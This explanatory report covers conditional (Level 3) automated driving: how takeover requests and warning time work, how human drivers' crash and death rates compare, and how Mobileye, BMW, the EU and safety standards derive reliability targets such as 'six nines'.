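# Reliability targets for automated driving and the warning time drivers need

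## What happens when a car hands control back to its driver

In conditional automation, a car drives itself on certain roads and the person in the driver's seat may look away, but that person must take over when the car signals that it cannot go on. Engineers and regulators call this Level 3, after its place on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The driver assistance in many new cars, which a person must watch the whole time, is lower on the scale, and driverless taxis, which need nobody at the wheel, are higher. The safety of a Level 3 car depends partly on a backup driver who may be reading email or watching television.

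The market for such cars is small and unsettled. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold Level 3 systems, but both have dropped them for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. BMW left its system out of the facelifted 7 Series because too few customers wanted it, though development continues, as Padeanu reported in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Other makers plan to introduce such systems. Volkswagen's Chinese arm has started tests under a Level 3 permit in Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027, as Lambert reported in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system, first on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later on its large SUVs and pickups, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

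### Roadworks ahead

A driver is on a motorway in heavy traffic. She has switched on a traffic-jam system, taken her hands off the wheel and started a film on the central screen. A road crew has closed her lane ahead.

A driver could realistically be watching a film when the car hands back control. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* advertises streaming video as a way for commuters to use their time in motorway tailbacks. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) is the best guide to the handover, and explains the design of one such system step by step.

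The system works only inside its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. Drive Pilot's domain covers motorways with separated carriageways and no junctions other than slip roads. The lane markings must be clear enough for the sensors, the weather must be fair, and there must be no tunnels or toll booths. The version that Mercedes-Benz described for heavy traffic and jams was limited to 60 km/h on German motorways. A detailed digital map marks the permitted stretches, and the system will not switch on outside them.

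Some limits of the domain are permanent, such as a tunnel, which the map can include years in advance. Others, such as heavy rain, fog and temporary construction sites, can appear within an hour, and the car has to detect them through its sensors or traffic data sent to its map. In the driver's case, the system can no longer drive on the road, although nothing in the car has broken.

When the system detects this, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume driving. In Drive Pilot, a status display pulses red, a warning interrupts whatever is on the central screen, and sounds or vibrations reinforce it. The car also shows the reason for the request. UNECE, the United Nations commission behind many countries' vehicle regulations, calls this signal a transition demand. Its rules for automated lane keeping require the screen to suspend the film when the signal is issued.

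While the driver gets ready to take over, the car keeps steering, keeps its distance and will brake hard for a sudden hazard. The driver looks up from the screen, puts her hands on the wheel, works out which lane is closed and what the cars around her are doing, and then steers or brakes. These steps overlap and do not always happen in that order. A startled driver may well touch the brake before she understands the situation.

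### Measuring the handover

Because the steps overlap, researchers must choose which moment counts as the takeover. Some use the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 publications on the subject, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer the first conscious input, because hands can return by reflex while the driver's attention is still elsewhere. Experimenters usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than a tenth of its travel.

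That choice gives the first of three quantities. Takeover time is the number of seconds between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. It is typically a few seconds, with a long tail of slower people. The time budget, or lead time, is the number of seconds between the request and the moment the car can no longer handle the situation. What remains of the budget once the driver has made that first input is the takeover buffer, in which she must finish understanding the scene and complete the manoeuvre. So:

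time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

A designer can't know the takeover time in advance, so they have to predict it and add a buffer large enough to cover the error in that prediction. Liang and colleagues use "buffer" in this sense. After the event, an experimenter can calculate the actual buffer by subtraction.

If the car detects the roadworks 300 metres ahead while travelling at a steady 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the time budget is 300 ÷ 16.7, about 18 seconds. A driver who first steers after 4 seconds has a buffer of 14 seconds and some 230 metres of road in which to change lane. At 120 km/h, the same 300 metres last only 9 seconds, so the same takeover time leaves a buffer of 5 seconds. To give its driver the same buffer as before, a faster car needs to detect the roadworks from further away or slow down as soon as it issues the request.

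### When nobody responds

If the driver does not take over, perhaps because they have fainted or are too absorbed in a film to react, the car brings itself to a halt. This is a fallback stop, which regulators call a minimal risk manoeuvre. Drive Pilot waits ten seconds for a response, according to Good Morning America, and then brakes to a standstill in its own lane. While braking, it switches on the hazard lamps, repeats the request to take over and still avoids collisions where it can. Once stationary, it keeps the car from rolling, places an emergency call and unlocks the doors for rescuers.

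The time budget has to cover both the wait for the driver and the stop. In the illustrative case, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 167 metres during the ten-second wait, which leaves 133 metres, enough for a gentle stop. At 120 km/h, the car would reach the roadworks one second before the wait ended.

Mercedes-Benz tries to make unanswered takeover requests rare. A camera checks that the driver is awake and in the seat, and if not, the car issues a warning and then a takeover request. The driver can also take back control at any time by steering, using a pedal or pressing a button, and the software filters out accidental knocks of the wheel.

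### Who must notice, and who must act

SAE's scale has six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because in all three the car looks to a passenger as if it is driving itself. They differ in whether the car or the person must notice a problem, and in which of the two must deal with it.

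| Level | Who must notice a problem | Who must deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, supervised automation | The driver, who watches the road throughout | The driver, at once |
| Level 3, conditional automation | The car, apart from obvious mechanical faults | The car at first, then the person after a takeover request |
| Level 4 | The car | The car, including the stop if it cannot continue |

At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. If the car fails to detect a stationary lorry, it doesn't have to warn the driver, because the driver is responsible for spotting the lorry. According to the web guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

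A Level 3 user does not have to watch anything but must be able to respond. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) calls this state receptivity and compares it to the way people notice a fire alarm when it rings, even though they have not been monitoring it. In CAR magazine's *We try Personal Pilot*, a tester using a Level 3 system in a BMW i7 was watching television when the car came upon a cardboard box in its lane that he had not seen. The car stopped safely and alerted him with lights and sounds. With a Level 2 system, he would have been responsible for noticing the box himself.

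Levels 3 and 4 are harder to tell apart, since the Level 3 car in the roadworks example can also stop by itself. The difference is that a Level 4 system must be able to do so wherever it operates. In *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, ISO and SAE International (2021) allow that a Level 3 system may reach a safe stop in some circumstances, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but not in others. They expect it to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then rely on the driver to take over. A Level 4 system may also ask a passenger to take over, but it can stop safely without a response, so the passenger can sleep.

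A level describes the function in use and the role its designers gave the person using it, so one car can offer several levels. A driver may mistake Level 2 for Level 3 and look away when she still has to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz therefore lights its Level 3 controls in turquoise and its Level 2 controls in green.

### Problems that arrive without a request

The roadworks were a favourable case because the car detected them in time. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' association, says that in rare situations, such as a mechanical failure, the driver may have to take over without any request. If a tyre bursts, for example, the driver feels the car handling badly and is supposed to respond, even while watching a film. Subtler faults give no such clue. SAE International's 2018 text does not expect a Level 3 user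 to notice, for instance, that the glass has dropped out of a wing mirror.

Errors that neither the car nor the driver detects are more troubling. The system might misread the closed lane as open and drive towards the barrier with no sign of trouble on its display. This is an unwarned failure, in which the car makes no takeover request or makes one too late for the driver to use. A request half a second before the barrier would therefore count as an unwarned failure. Warning coverage is the share of situations the system cannot handle in which it makes a timely request. If the system meets 100 such situations and makes a timely request in 90, its coverage is 90%.

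Some crashes do not count against the system. Mercedes-Benz gives the example of a deer that leaps out directly in front of the car. Neither a human nor an automated driver has any lead time, and a collision may be unavoidable.

### How often is too often

Engineers compare systems by their failure rate, the average number of failures per mile or per hour. Its inverse is the mean distance or mean time between failures. For example, if a fleet of cars drives one million miles and fails four times, its failure rate is 4 per million miles and its mean distance between failures is 250,000 miles.

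A failure rate means nothing without its unit. If those cars average 25 miles per hour in traffic, the same record amounts to one failure per 10,000 hours. If each trip is 10 miles long, it amounts to one failure per 25,000 trips.

A car may fail well before it reaches the mean of 250,000 miles. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−*rd*). At an average of one failure per 250,000 miles, the chance of driving that far without one is e^(−1), or about 37%. Nearly two in three cars would have failed at least once by then, some of them in their first week.

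For a Level 3 car, a single failure rate still doesn't show whether the driver got a warning, which matters most. A car that hands back control at roadworks every week, always with ample warning, is a nuisance to own, but one that misreads roadworks once a year without warning its driver may kill somebody. A rate that counts every situation the system could not handle makes the first car look about fifty times worse.

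A car that never warns its driver must almost never fail, because the driver is looking at a screen when it does. If the car warns in time, it can be allowed to reach its limits more often. How much more often is the central question in setting a reliability target for these cars, and engineering alone cannot settle it. The answer depends on how many of its limits the system can predict and how early, what drivers do in the seconds they get, and how safely the car can stop when they do nothing.

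## How often human drivers crash and kill

Vehicles in the United States travel about 91 million miles for each death on the road. An estimated 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The count includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as well as people in cars, and covers anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash. Reliability targets for automated cars usually start from a rate like this one.

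The rate reached 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and has fallen every year since, so a car that only matched human drivers in 2021 would have been 25% more dangerous than they were in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The fair comparison is with 1.05 for the first half of 2025, because the rate has been lower in the first half of the year than in the second every year since 2014. The 2025 rate of 1.10 remains the best figure for a full year.

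The National Safety Council, a non-profit, publishes higher numbers. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the same six months. Part of the difference arises because the council counts people who die up to a year after the crash. Comparing an automated fleet with human drivers requires the same cut-off for both.

### Injuries and ordinary crashes

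Only a tiny share of recorded crashes are fatal. The table covers 2024, the latest year with full counts for every kind of crash. The counts come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), except for the last row. That row is an NSC estimate that includes crashes not reported to the police.

| United States, 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Mean distance between events |
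|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million miles |
| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 | 91 million miles |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million miles |
| Injury crashes | 1.68 million | 51 | 2.0 million miles |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 530,000 miles |
| All crashes, including unreported | 13.1 million | 398 | 250,000 miles |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 2.1. Two drivers who scrape bumpers may not report it to the police, whereas an automated car's sensors can record every contact. If its maker logs all of these contacts and they are compared with human drivers' police-reported crashes, the car looks about twice as bad as it is.

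The correction is approximate because NSC counts injuries for which someone consulted a doctor, whereas NHTSA bases its injury figures on police reports. Deaths need no such correction, because NHTSA takes a census of them.

### From miles to hours

Engineers often state failure rates per hour, so the human rate needs converting. The sum is simple:

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour

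The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or 3.3 deaths in 10 million hours of driving. A car driven day and night at that speed would average one death about every 350 years. At 60 mph, the same rate per mile gives 6.6 deaths in 10 million hours and halves the interval between deaths.

Both speeds are assumptions. The national death statistics record miles, not hours, and a real average has to include time spent at red lights and in queues. An assumed average of 25 mph gives 2.8 deaths per 10 million hours, and 40 mph gives 4.4. A target in hours therefore means little unless its author states the assumed speed.

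A footnote in the EU's rules for driverless vehicles gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that this is only an example and that a manufacturer may justify another measure, such as deaths per kilometre or per trip.

At an average speed of 30 mph, the EU figure equals 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate. Safer European roads may explain some of the gap, but the two figures also cover different traffic. The EU figure draws on data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, while the American total includes motorcyclists, who made up 16% of deaths in 2024.

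### Motorways are safer per mile

Level 3 cars are limited to roads that differ from the average road. Drive Pilot, for example, operates only on motorways. Interstates, the American equivalent, have far fewer deaths per mile than other roads. The rates below are the deaths in *Persons Fatally Injured in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2026) divided by the mileage in *Functional System Travel* (2025), both from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

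| Road type, United States, 2024 | Deaths | Billion miles | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban interstates | 3,095 | 583 | 0.53 |
| Rural interstates | 1,783 | 272 | 0.66 |
| All interstates | 4,878 | 854 | 0.57 |
| Urban main roads (principal arterials) | 7,990 | 478 | 1.67 |
| Rural major collectors, which link small towns | 3,822 | 171 | 2.24 |
| All roads | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

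Interstates carry 26% of the miles and account for 12% of the deaths. They have no crossings, hardly any pedestrians and a barrier or wide strip between opposing traffic. The limit for a motorway-only system should therefore be 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the rate for all roads. If a hypothetical system had a rate of 0.8, its maker could truthfully advertise it as a third safer than the average American driver, even though 40% more people would die than if its owners had driven those motorways themselves.

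The limit is probably a little stricter by now. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates that interstate deaths fell about 6% in 2025, and that they fell 10% in urban areas but rose 1% in rural ones.

Death rates on interstates also vary by state. In 2024, there were 0.78 deaths per 100 million miles in Texas and 0.30 in Massachusetts. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that a threshold may be specific to the operating domain and, where relevant, to the country where the car goes on sale.

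Motorways lose much of their safety advantage when deaths are counted per hour instead of per mile. The interstate rate of 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles is equivalent to 3.4 deaths in 10 million hours at an assumed 60 mph, while the all-roads rate for the same year is equivalent to 3.6 at an assumed 30 mph. An hour on the motorway is then about as dangerous as an hour on the average road, because the driver covers twice the distance. Multiplying the all-roads rate by a motorway speed would give 7.1 deaths in 10 million hours, a limit twice as lenient as it should be.

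A human benchmark is harder to set for a traffic-jam system. FHWA sorts deaths by type of road, not by traffic speed, so its tables have no rate for queues alone. The interstate average of 0.57 is probably too lenient, because deaths are presumably rarer in a queue moving at 37 mph, the old speed limit for Drive Pilot, than in free-flowing traffic at night.

### Which driver to compare with

The rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths caused by drivers who were drunk, exhausted or reading a text message. Including these deaths makes the rate easier for automated cars to match, and people disagree about whether they should be counted in the comparison.

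The EU's indicative figure uses the average driver as its standard because it is based on accident data that include all drivers. The argument for this standard is that if a car kills fewer people than the drivers it replaces, each year of delay means more deaths, even if a careful driver would have done better still. Safety engineers call the underlying requirement a positive risk balance, which means that using the system must cause less harm on average than human driving in the same conditions.

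Critics would compare an automated car with a sober, attentive driver rather than the average driver, because a computer never drinks or dozes. A car that matched the average driver's death rate without any drunk or sleepy driving would have to make other mistakes far more often than a sober person does, and the public is unlikely to forgive those.

In the United States, 11,904 people died in 2024 in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, according to NHTSA. They made up 30% of all road deaths. Excluding them lowers the death rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles, which is a rough estimate of the rate for sober drivers.

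Crashes involving distracted drivers killed 3,208 people, and those involving drowsy drivers killed 644. Removing these deaths too leaves a rate between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on how many of those drivers had also been drinking. Crashes involving speeding killed 11,288 people. About a third of the drunk car drivers in fatal crashes were also speeding. Removing the speeding deaths, with an allowance for that overlap, lowers the rate to roughly 0.5 or 0.6. A driver who is sober, alert and within the speed limit may therefore be about twice as safe as the average driver.

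These subtractions are crude. They remove the drunk drivers' deaths but leave their miles in the total, which makes sober driving look slightly safer than it is. They also remove crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one, a risk that sober drivers and automated cars still face. However, distraction and drowsiness leave little evidence for the police, so the official counts are probably too low and the subtractions remove too few of those deaths.

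The right benchmark depends on whose driving the automated car replaces. Over 100 billion miles, a hypothetical car with a rate of 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would result in about 290 fewer deaths than average drivers, but about 70 more than sober drivers, whose rate is 0.83.

The death rate for sober drivers seems the better benchmark for Level 3. A Level 3 car needs somebody fit to take over, so it should not be replacing drunk driving, as a driverless taxi can. It does replace some distracted and drowsy driving, and should get credit for that. Assuming alcohol plays the same part in deaths on interstates as elsewhere, the limit for a motorway system would be about 0.40 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the headline rate.

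The UN rules for Level 3 systems and the EU rules for driverless ones use yet another benchmark driver. Both define an unreasonable risk as one that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). The EU rules give no figure for this driver's risk. The manufacturer must propose its own criteria, taking into account any available data on accidents and careful drivers, according to Ciuffo and colleagues. If "competent and careful" means sober, alert and within the speed limit, the rough estimate above would put the standard at about half the average death rate.

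The phrase also allows a test of individual crashes. The definition refers to an overall level of risk, which suggests a rate, but the UN rules also refer to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so an assessor could ask whether a careful driver would have avoided each crash. A car that prevented hundreds of ordinary crashes and then drove into a stationary lorry in clear daylight could pass the test based on rates and fail the one based on individual crashes. Defenders of the average-driver standard would keep that car on the road, but many regulators would find it hard to do so.

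### Deaths, injuries and blame

Whether a report counts crashes or deaths can change which roads look more dangerous. On Texas interstates in 2025, urban stretches had 144 crashes per 100 million miles and rural stretches had 47, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Statewide Traffic Crash Rates 2025* (2026). Yet in FHWA's figures for 2024, the rural stretches had the higher death rate, 0.89 per 100 million miles against 0.74. City traffic produces many low-speed collisions, while a crash on an empty rural motorway tends to happen at full speed. An automated system that handled queues well but was bad at spotting obstacles at 70 mph would reduce crashes but increase deaths.

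Death rates also depend on more than how well people drive. Of the car, van and pickup occupants killed in 2024 whose seat belt use was known, 48% were not wearing one. A car that won't drive itself until everyone has buckled up would save some of those people even if it drove no better than a human. Passenger cars had 1.05 occupant deaths per 100 million miles and light trucks, which include SUVs, had 0.63, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. About 62% of the passenger-vehicle occupants killed were in vehicles at least ten years old. Level 3 systems come in new and expensive cars, so comparing them with the whole American fleet attributes lives saved by airbags to the software.

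Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, and a few severe crashes distort their rates less. Police record about 170 crashes for every fatal one, so evidence on them builds up much faster. A car that rarely has minor crashes is also likely to be better at avoiding fatal ones. But that link comes from observing human drivers, and software may fail differently.

The baseline changes again if we count only the crashes a driver caused. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, according to NSC figures based on NHTSA data. There were 188 crashes per 100 million miles, but the average vehicle was in 332 over that distance because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If exactly one driver were to blame for each crash, the average driver would cause 188. For fatal crashes, the average vehicle was in 1.69 and the average driver would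 cause 1.10. Comparing every crash an automated car is in with the 188 an average driver would cause makes the car look 77% worse than it is.

Leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault can hide a defect in an automated car, though it seems fairer because no software can stop a drunk driver from ramming the car at a red light. A car that brakes hard for shadows will get hit from behind, and the police will usually blame the driver who was following. The problem is worse for a Level 3 car. If the car requests a takeover one second before a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel and hits the barrier, the police may record that a human was driving. A fair count has to include crashes in the seconds after a takeover request, whoever was steering.

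## What "six nines" means and how targets are derived

In *Correction to article* (16 December 2015), Tesla objected to an article about a man who had built a self-driving car on his own. The company argued that one person might get a demonstration to work on a known stretch of road, but could not produce a system fit for sale. Tesla wrote that making a machine learning system 99% correct is relatively easy, but reaching 99.9999%, "which is where it ultimately needs to be", is vastly more difficult.

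Engineers call 99.9999% reliability "six nines". It means one failure in a million tries, but Tesla did not define a try. Its example was software that usually recognises a dog in a picture but occasionally calls it a potted plant, which would be a serious problem at 70 mph. That suggests a try is one picture, but a reader could equally take it to mean a mile, an hour or a trip.

### One in a million of what

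The table shows how much the unit matters. It assumes, for illustration, an average speed of 30 mph, trips of 10 miles and a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

| One failure in a million | Hours between failures | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 million | 30 million |
| Trips | 333,000 | 10 million |
| Miles | 33,000 | 1 million |
| Seconds | 278 | 8,300 |
| Camera frames | 9.3 | 278 |

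Six nines per hour is 108,000 times as strict as six nines per frame. Someone who drives 14,000 miles a year would have a failure about once every 2,100 years at six nines per hour, about once every 71 years at six nines per mile, and about once a week at six nines per frame.

Hardly any bad frames cause a crash. If they all did, a weekly failure would be intolerable. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), an engineer at Intel, asked whether a sensor that identifies an object correctly in 59 of 60 frames has failed at all, and proposed counting an error only if it could lead to a crash. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road would not count, because the car had no reason to react to it.

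Errors also come in runs. A camera blinded by low sun may miss the same lorry in thirty consecutive frames, so converting an error rate per frame into a crash rate per hour requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Some targets are still published without units. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) wrote that safety-critical driving requires cutting error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, the same step from two nines to six that Tesla described. Shashua runs Mobileye, which supplies cameras and driving software, and Shalev-Shwartz works there. They use "error" to mean loss, the quantity a neural network minimises in training, which isn't a crash rate. They argue that more data alone will not be enough. If loss falls only with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting it ten-thousandfold takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data.

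### Human drivers in nines

If *p* is the chance of failure per unit of distance or time, the number of nines is −log₁₀(*p*), so the same safety record gives a different number of nines depending on the unit. American drivers in 2024 had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or 7.9 nines. At 30 mph, that is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 6.4 nines, and 10⁻¹⁰ per second, or ten nines.

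Human drivers therefore already exceed six nines, both per mile and per hour, if failure means a death. A car that killed someone once every million hours would be almost three times as deadly as the average American driver, and one that killed someone once every million miles would be 83 times as deadly.

Ordinary crashes give fewer nines. Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time* divides 5.25 million crashes by 2.9 trillion miles, or one crash every 552,983 miles. That is 5.7 nines per mile, or 4.3 nines per hour at 30 mph.

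Long strings of nines are also easy to get wrong. Jalopnik gives the level an automated car must beat as 99.9982%, which omits a nine and would allow one crash every 56,000 miles, ten times the human rate. The article also calculates that a typical driver with 99.9% crash-free miles would spend 14.3 miles a year crashing, when she would actually have about 14 crashes a year. At the real human rate, she would have one every 39 years. The mean distance between crashes gives the same information and is much harder to misread.

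### A thousandfold improvement by analogy

Mobileye's best-known target is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, or one death in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derived it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They took the human death rate to be one per million hours of driving and assumed that society would accept machines as drivers only if the rate fell by a factor of a thousand.

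Their starting figure is too high for the United States, the country whose statistics they cite. At their assumed speed of 30 mph, one death per million hours equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the actual rate in 2024. The target is about a 360-fold improvement on that actual rate. If every vehicle in the country met it, roughly 110 people a year would die on American roads instead of 39,254.

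The factor of a thousand rests on an analogy. In a footnote, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors attribute it to the fatality rate of airbags and to aviation standards. They give 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing will come off an aircraft in mid-air, without saying whether that is per hour or per flight. The comparison is loose, because losing a wing is one of many ways an aircraft can crash, while the target for the car covers every way it can kill. It does hold in that someone watching a film in an eyes-off car can do as little about a lorry the system has missed as an airline passenger can about a lost wing.

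The authors also accept that no car can avoid every crash. A car hemmed in on a busy motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. As long as human drivers share the road, one death in a billion hours is therefore plausible only as a limit on deaths the car itself causes.

The number was also used to argue that manufacturers need formal rules for safe driving instead of relying on road tests, because demonstrating such a rate by driving would take some 30 billion miles.

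### Counting a whole fleet's crashes

Shashua has also derived the factor of a thousand from fleet size. He gave one version at the CES trade show, as Spencer reported in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (2021), and an earlier one in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*. In both, human drivers go 50,000 hours between crashes, but he reaches that figure in different ways.

| | Earlier version | 2021 version |
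|---|---|---|
| Miles driven in the US each year | 3.2 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| Crashes each year | 6 million "accidents with injuries" | 6 million crashes of all kinds |
| Share counted against the driver | All | Half |
| Average speed | 10 mph | 20 mph |
| Human time between crashes | 50,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Fleet | 100,000 cars, each driving 5 hours a day | 50,000 cars, driving all the time |
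| Crashes if the fleet matches human drivers | 10 a day | 1 an hour |

Counting only half the crashes, to account for fault, doubles the interval between crashes, and doubling the speed halves it, so the two changes cancel out. In the earlier version, all police-reported crashes, about six million a year, are also mislabeled as injury crashes. Only 1.68 million crashes in 2024 injured anyone. With that count and the same 10 mph, human drivers would average nearly 200,000 hours between injury crashes.

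The rest is multiplication:

crashes per day = cars × hours per car per day ÷ mean time between crashes

In the earlier version, a fleet ten times better than human drivers has a crash every day. At a hundred times better it has one about every ten days, and at a thousand times better one about every three months. Shashua concluded that a thousandfold improvement, or 50 million hours between crashes, was the minimum an operator could accept.

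The weakness of this reasoning is that the formula ties the target to the size of the fleet, which affects the number of crashes but not the risk to each passenger. An operator with a million cars would need a standard ten times stricter than one with 100,000, even though passengers in identical cars would be equally safe in either fleet. Weast assumed a fleet of a million and calculated that, at one accident per million hours, it would have an accident every hour, which society might not accept. His target was 10 million hours between accidents, 200 times the human interval and a fifth of Shashua's.

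How often a company's crashes make the news depends on the size of its fleet, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. In the earlier example, the same passengers driving themselves would have had ten crashes a day, but these would have been spread among thousands of drivers and nobody would have connected them.

### The European figure

The EU's indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours includes no such multiplier, so a driverless vehicle only has to match the existing level of risk. The limit appears in a footnote to Annex II of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as a figure that manufacturers could use when driverless vehicles first go on sale.

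A later amendment to the rule left the figure unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for cars that park themselves and lifts a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for that use. It also amends several definitions and the annex on compliance checks, but does not change Annex II or its footnote.

The regulation defines unreasonable risk more loosely than the summary by Nolte and colleagues suggests. The definition compares the driverless vehicle with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, without specifying how well the human drives. The competent and careful driver appears only in Annex II, in the rule on manufacturers' own criteria.

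Because the figure in the footnote reflects all drivers, Ciuffo and colleagues allow a manufacturer to set itself a stricter limit. They warn that fatal crashes are an especially poor guide to careful driving because the people involved are not typical of competent drivers. They also suggest raising the standard over time.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the UN rules for Level 3 cars, unlike the EU's, don't explicitly link the criteria to the operating domain. A maker of a motorway system could therefore use the death rate for all roads, which is more lenient than the rate for motorways.

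### BMW's limit for each level of injury

BMW needed a criterion for a Level 3 car that it was about to sell. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the one behind its traffic-jam system, which drives on motorways at up to 60 km/h. They start from a positive risk balance and add a safety factor *k*, which is greater than 1:

*k* × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers

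The inequality must hold separately for injuries of any severity, for severe and fatal injuries together, and for deaths alone. A car that prevented thousands of bruises but killed more people than human drivers do would fail, though it might pass a test of total injuries.

Werling and colleagues illustrate the method with invented statistics. They suppose that a billion hours of manual driving in motorway jams result in 750 light injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. If *k* were 2, the system could cause at most 450 injuries of any kind in the same number of hours, including at most 75 that were severe or fatal and at most 5 deaths.

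Even without the safety factor, the limit on deaths in this example is one per 100 million hours, ten times as strict as the limit in the EU's footnote, because people rarely die in slow traffic. Restricting a system to safer roads reduces the harm it can do but raises the standard it has to meet, as Werling and colleagues acknowledge.

Only crashes that the system causes count against it. The human rate needs the same exclusion, or the comparison flatters the car.

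A limit for the whole car doesn't tell an engineer how good its sensors must be, so BMW's method divides the permitted risk among individual hazards. For a hazard that arises suddenly, the calculation is:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the system fails × chance of a collision × chance of an injury

In one illustrative case, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, and the car in front steers around it. This happens once every 50 hours. If the system does nothing, the car always hits the stopped vehicle, and one such crash in ten is fatal. The designers allow one death per billion hours from this hazard, so the system's chance of failure can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, or one failure in 2 million encounters. This is slightly better than six nines, measured per encounter.

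Some hazards are so rare that designers can accept the risk even if the system never reacts to them, such as a tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead. Werling and colleagues recommend leaving out automatic lane changes if they would require a lower failure rate than the sensors can achieve.

A positive risk balance is still an average over everyone on the road. BMW's three limits prevent fewer minor injuries from offsetting more deaths, but they don't prevent less harm to one group of people from offsetting more harm to another. A system that protects its occupants but endangers road workers could meet all three limits.

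### Integrity levels

Older safety standards also contain failure rates, but these are not targets for driving. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. Werling and colleagues give the following ranges.

| Integrity level | Failures per hour, for a function in constant use | Chance of failure on each demand, for a function in rare use |
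|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Six nines per hour falls on the border between the two lowest levels. Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹ is at the strict end of the highest level.

The car industry has its own standard, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D, D being the strictest. Engineers choose a level from tables, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver or other road users could still prevent the harm. The level may not match a calculated failure rate. The partly blocked lane is rated only level B, even though the risk calculation allows just one failure in 2 million encounters.

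The level then sets a limit on random hardware failures, such as a chip that burns out. Engineers check that a design meets this limit by adding up the known failure rates of its components. Software has no equivalent limit because there is no widely accepted way to measure its reliability statistically. Instead, a higher level requires more demanding methods of developing and testing the software.

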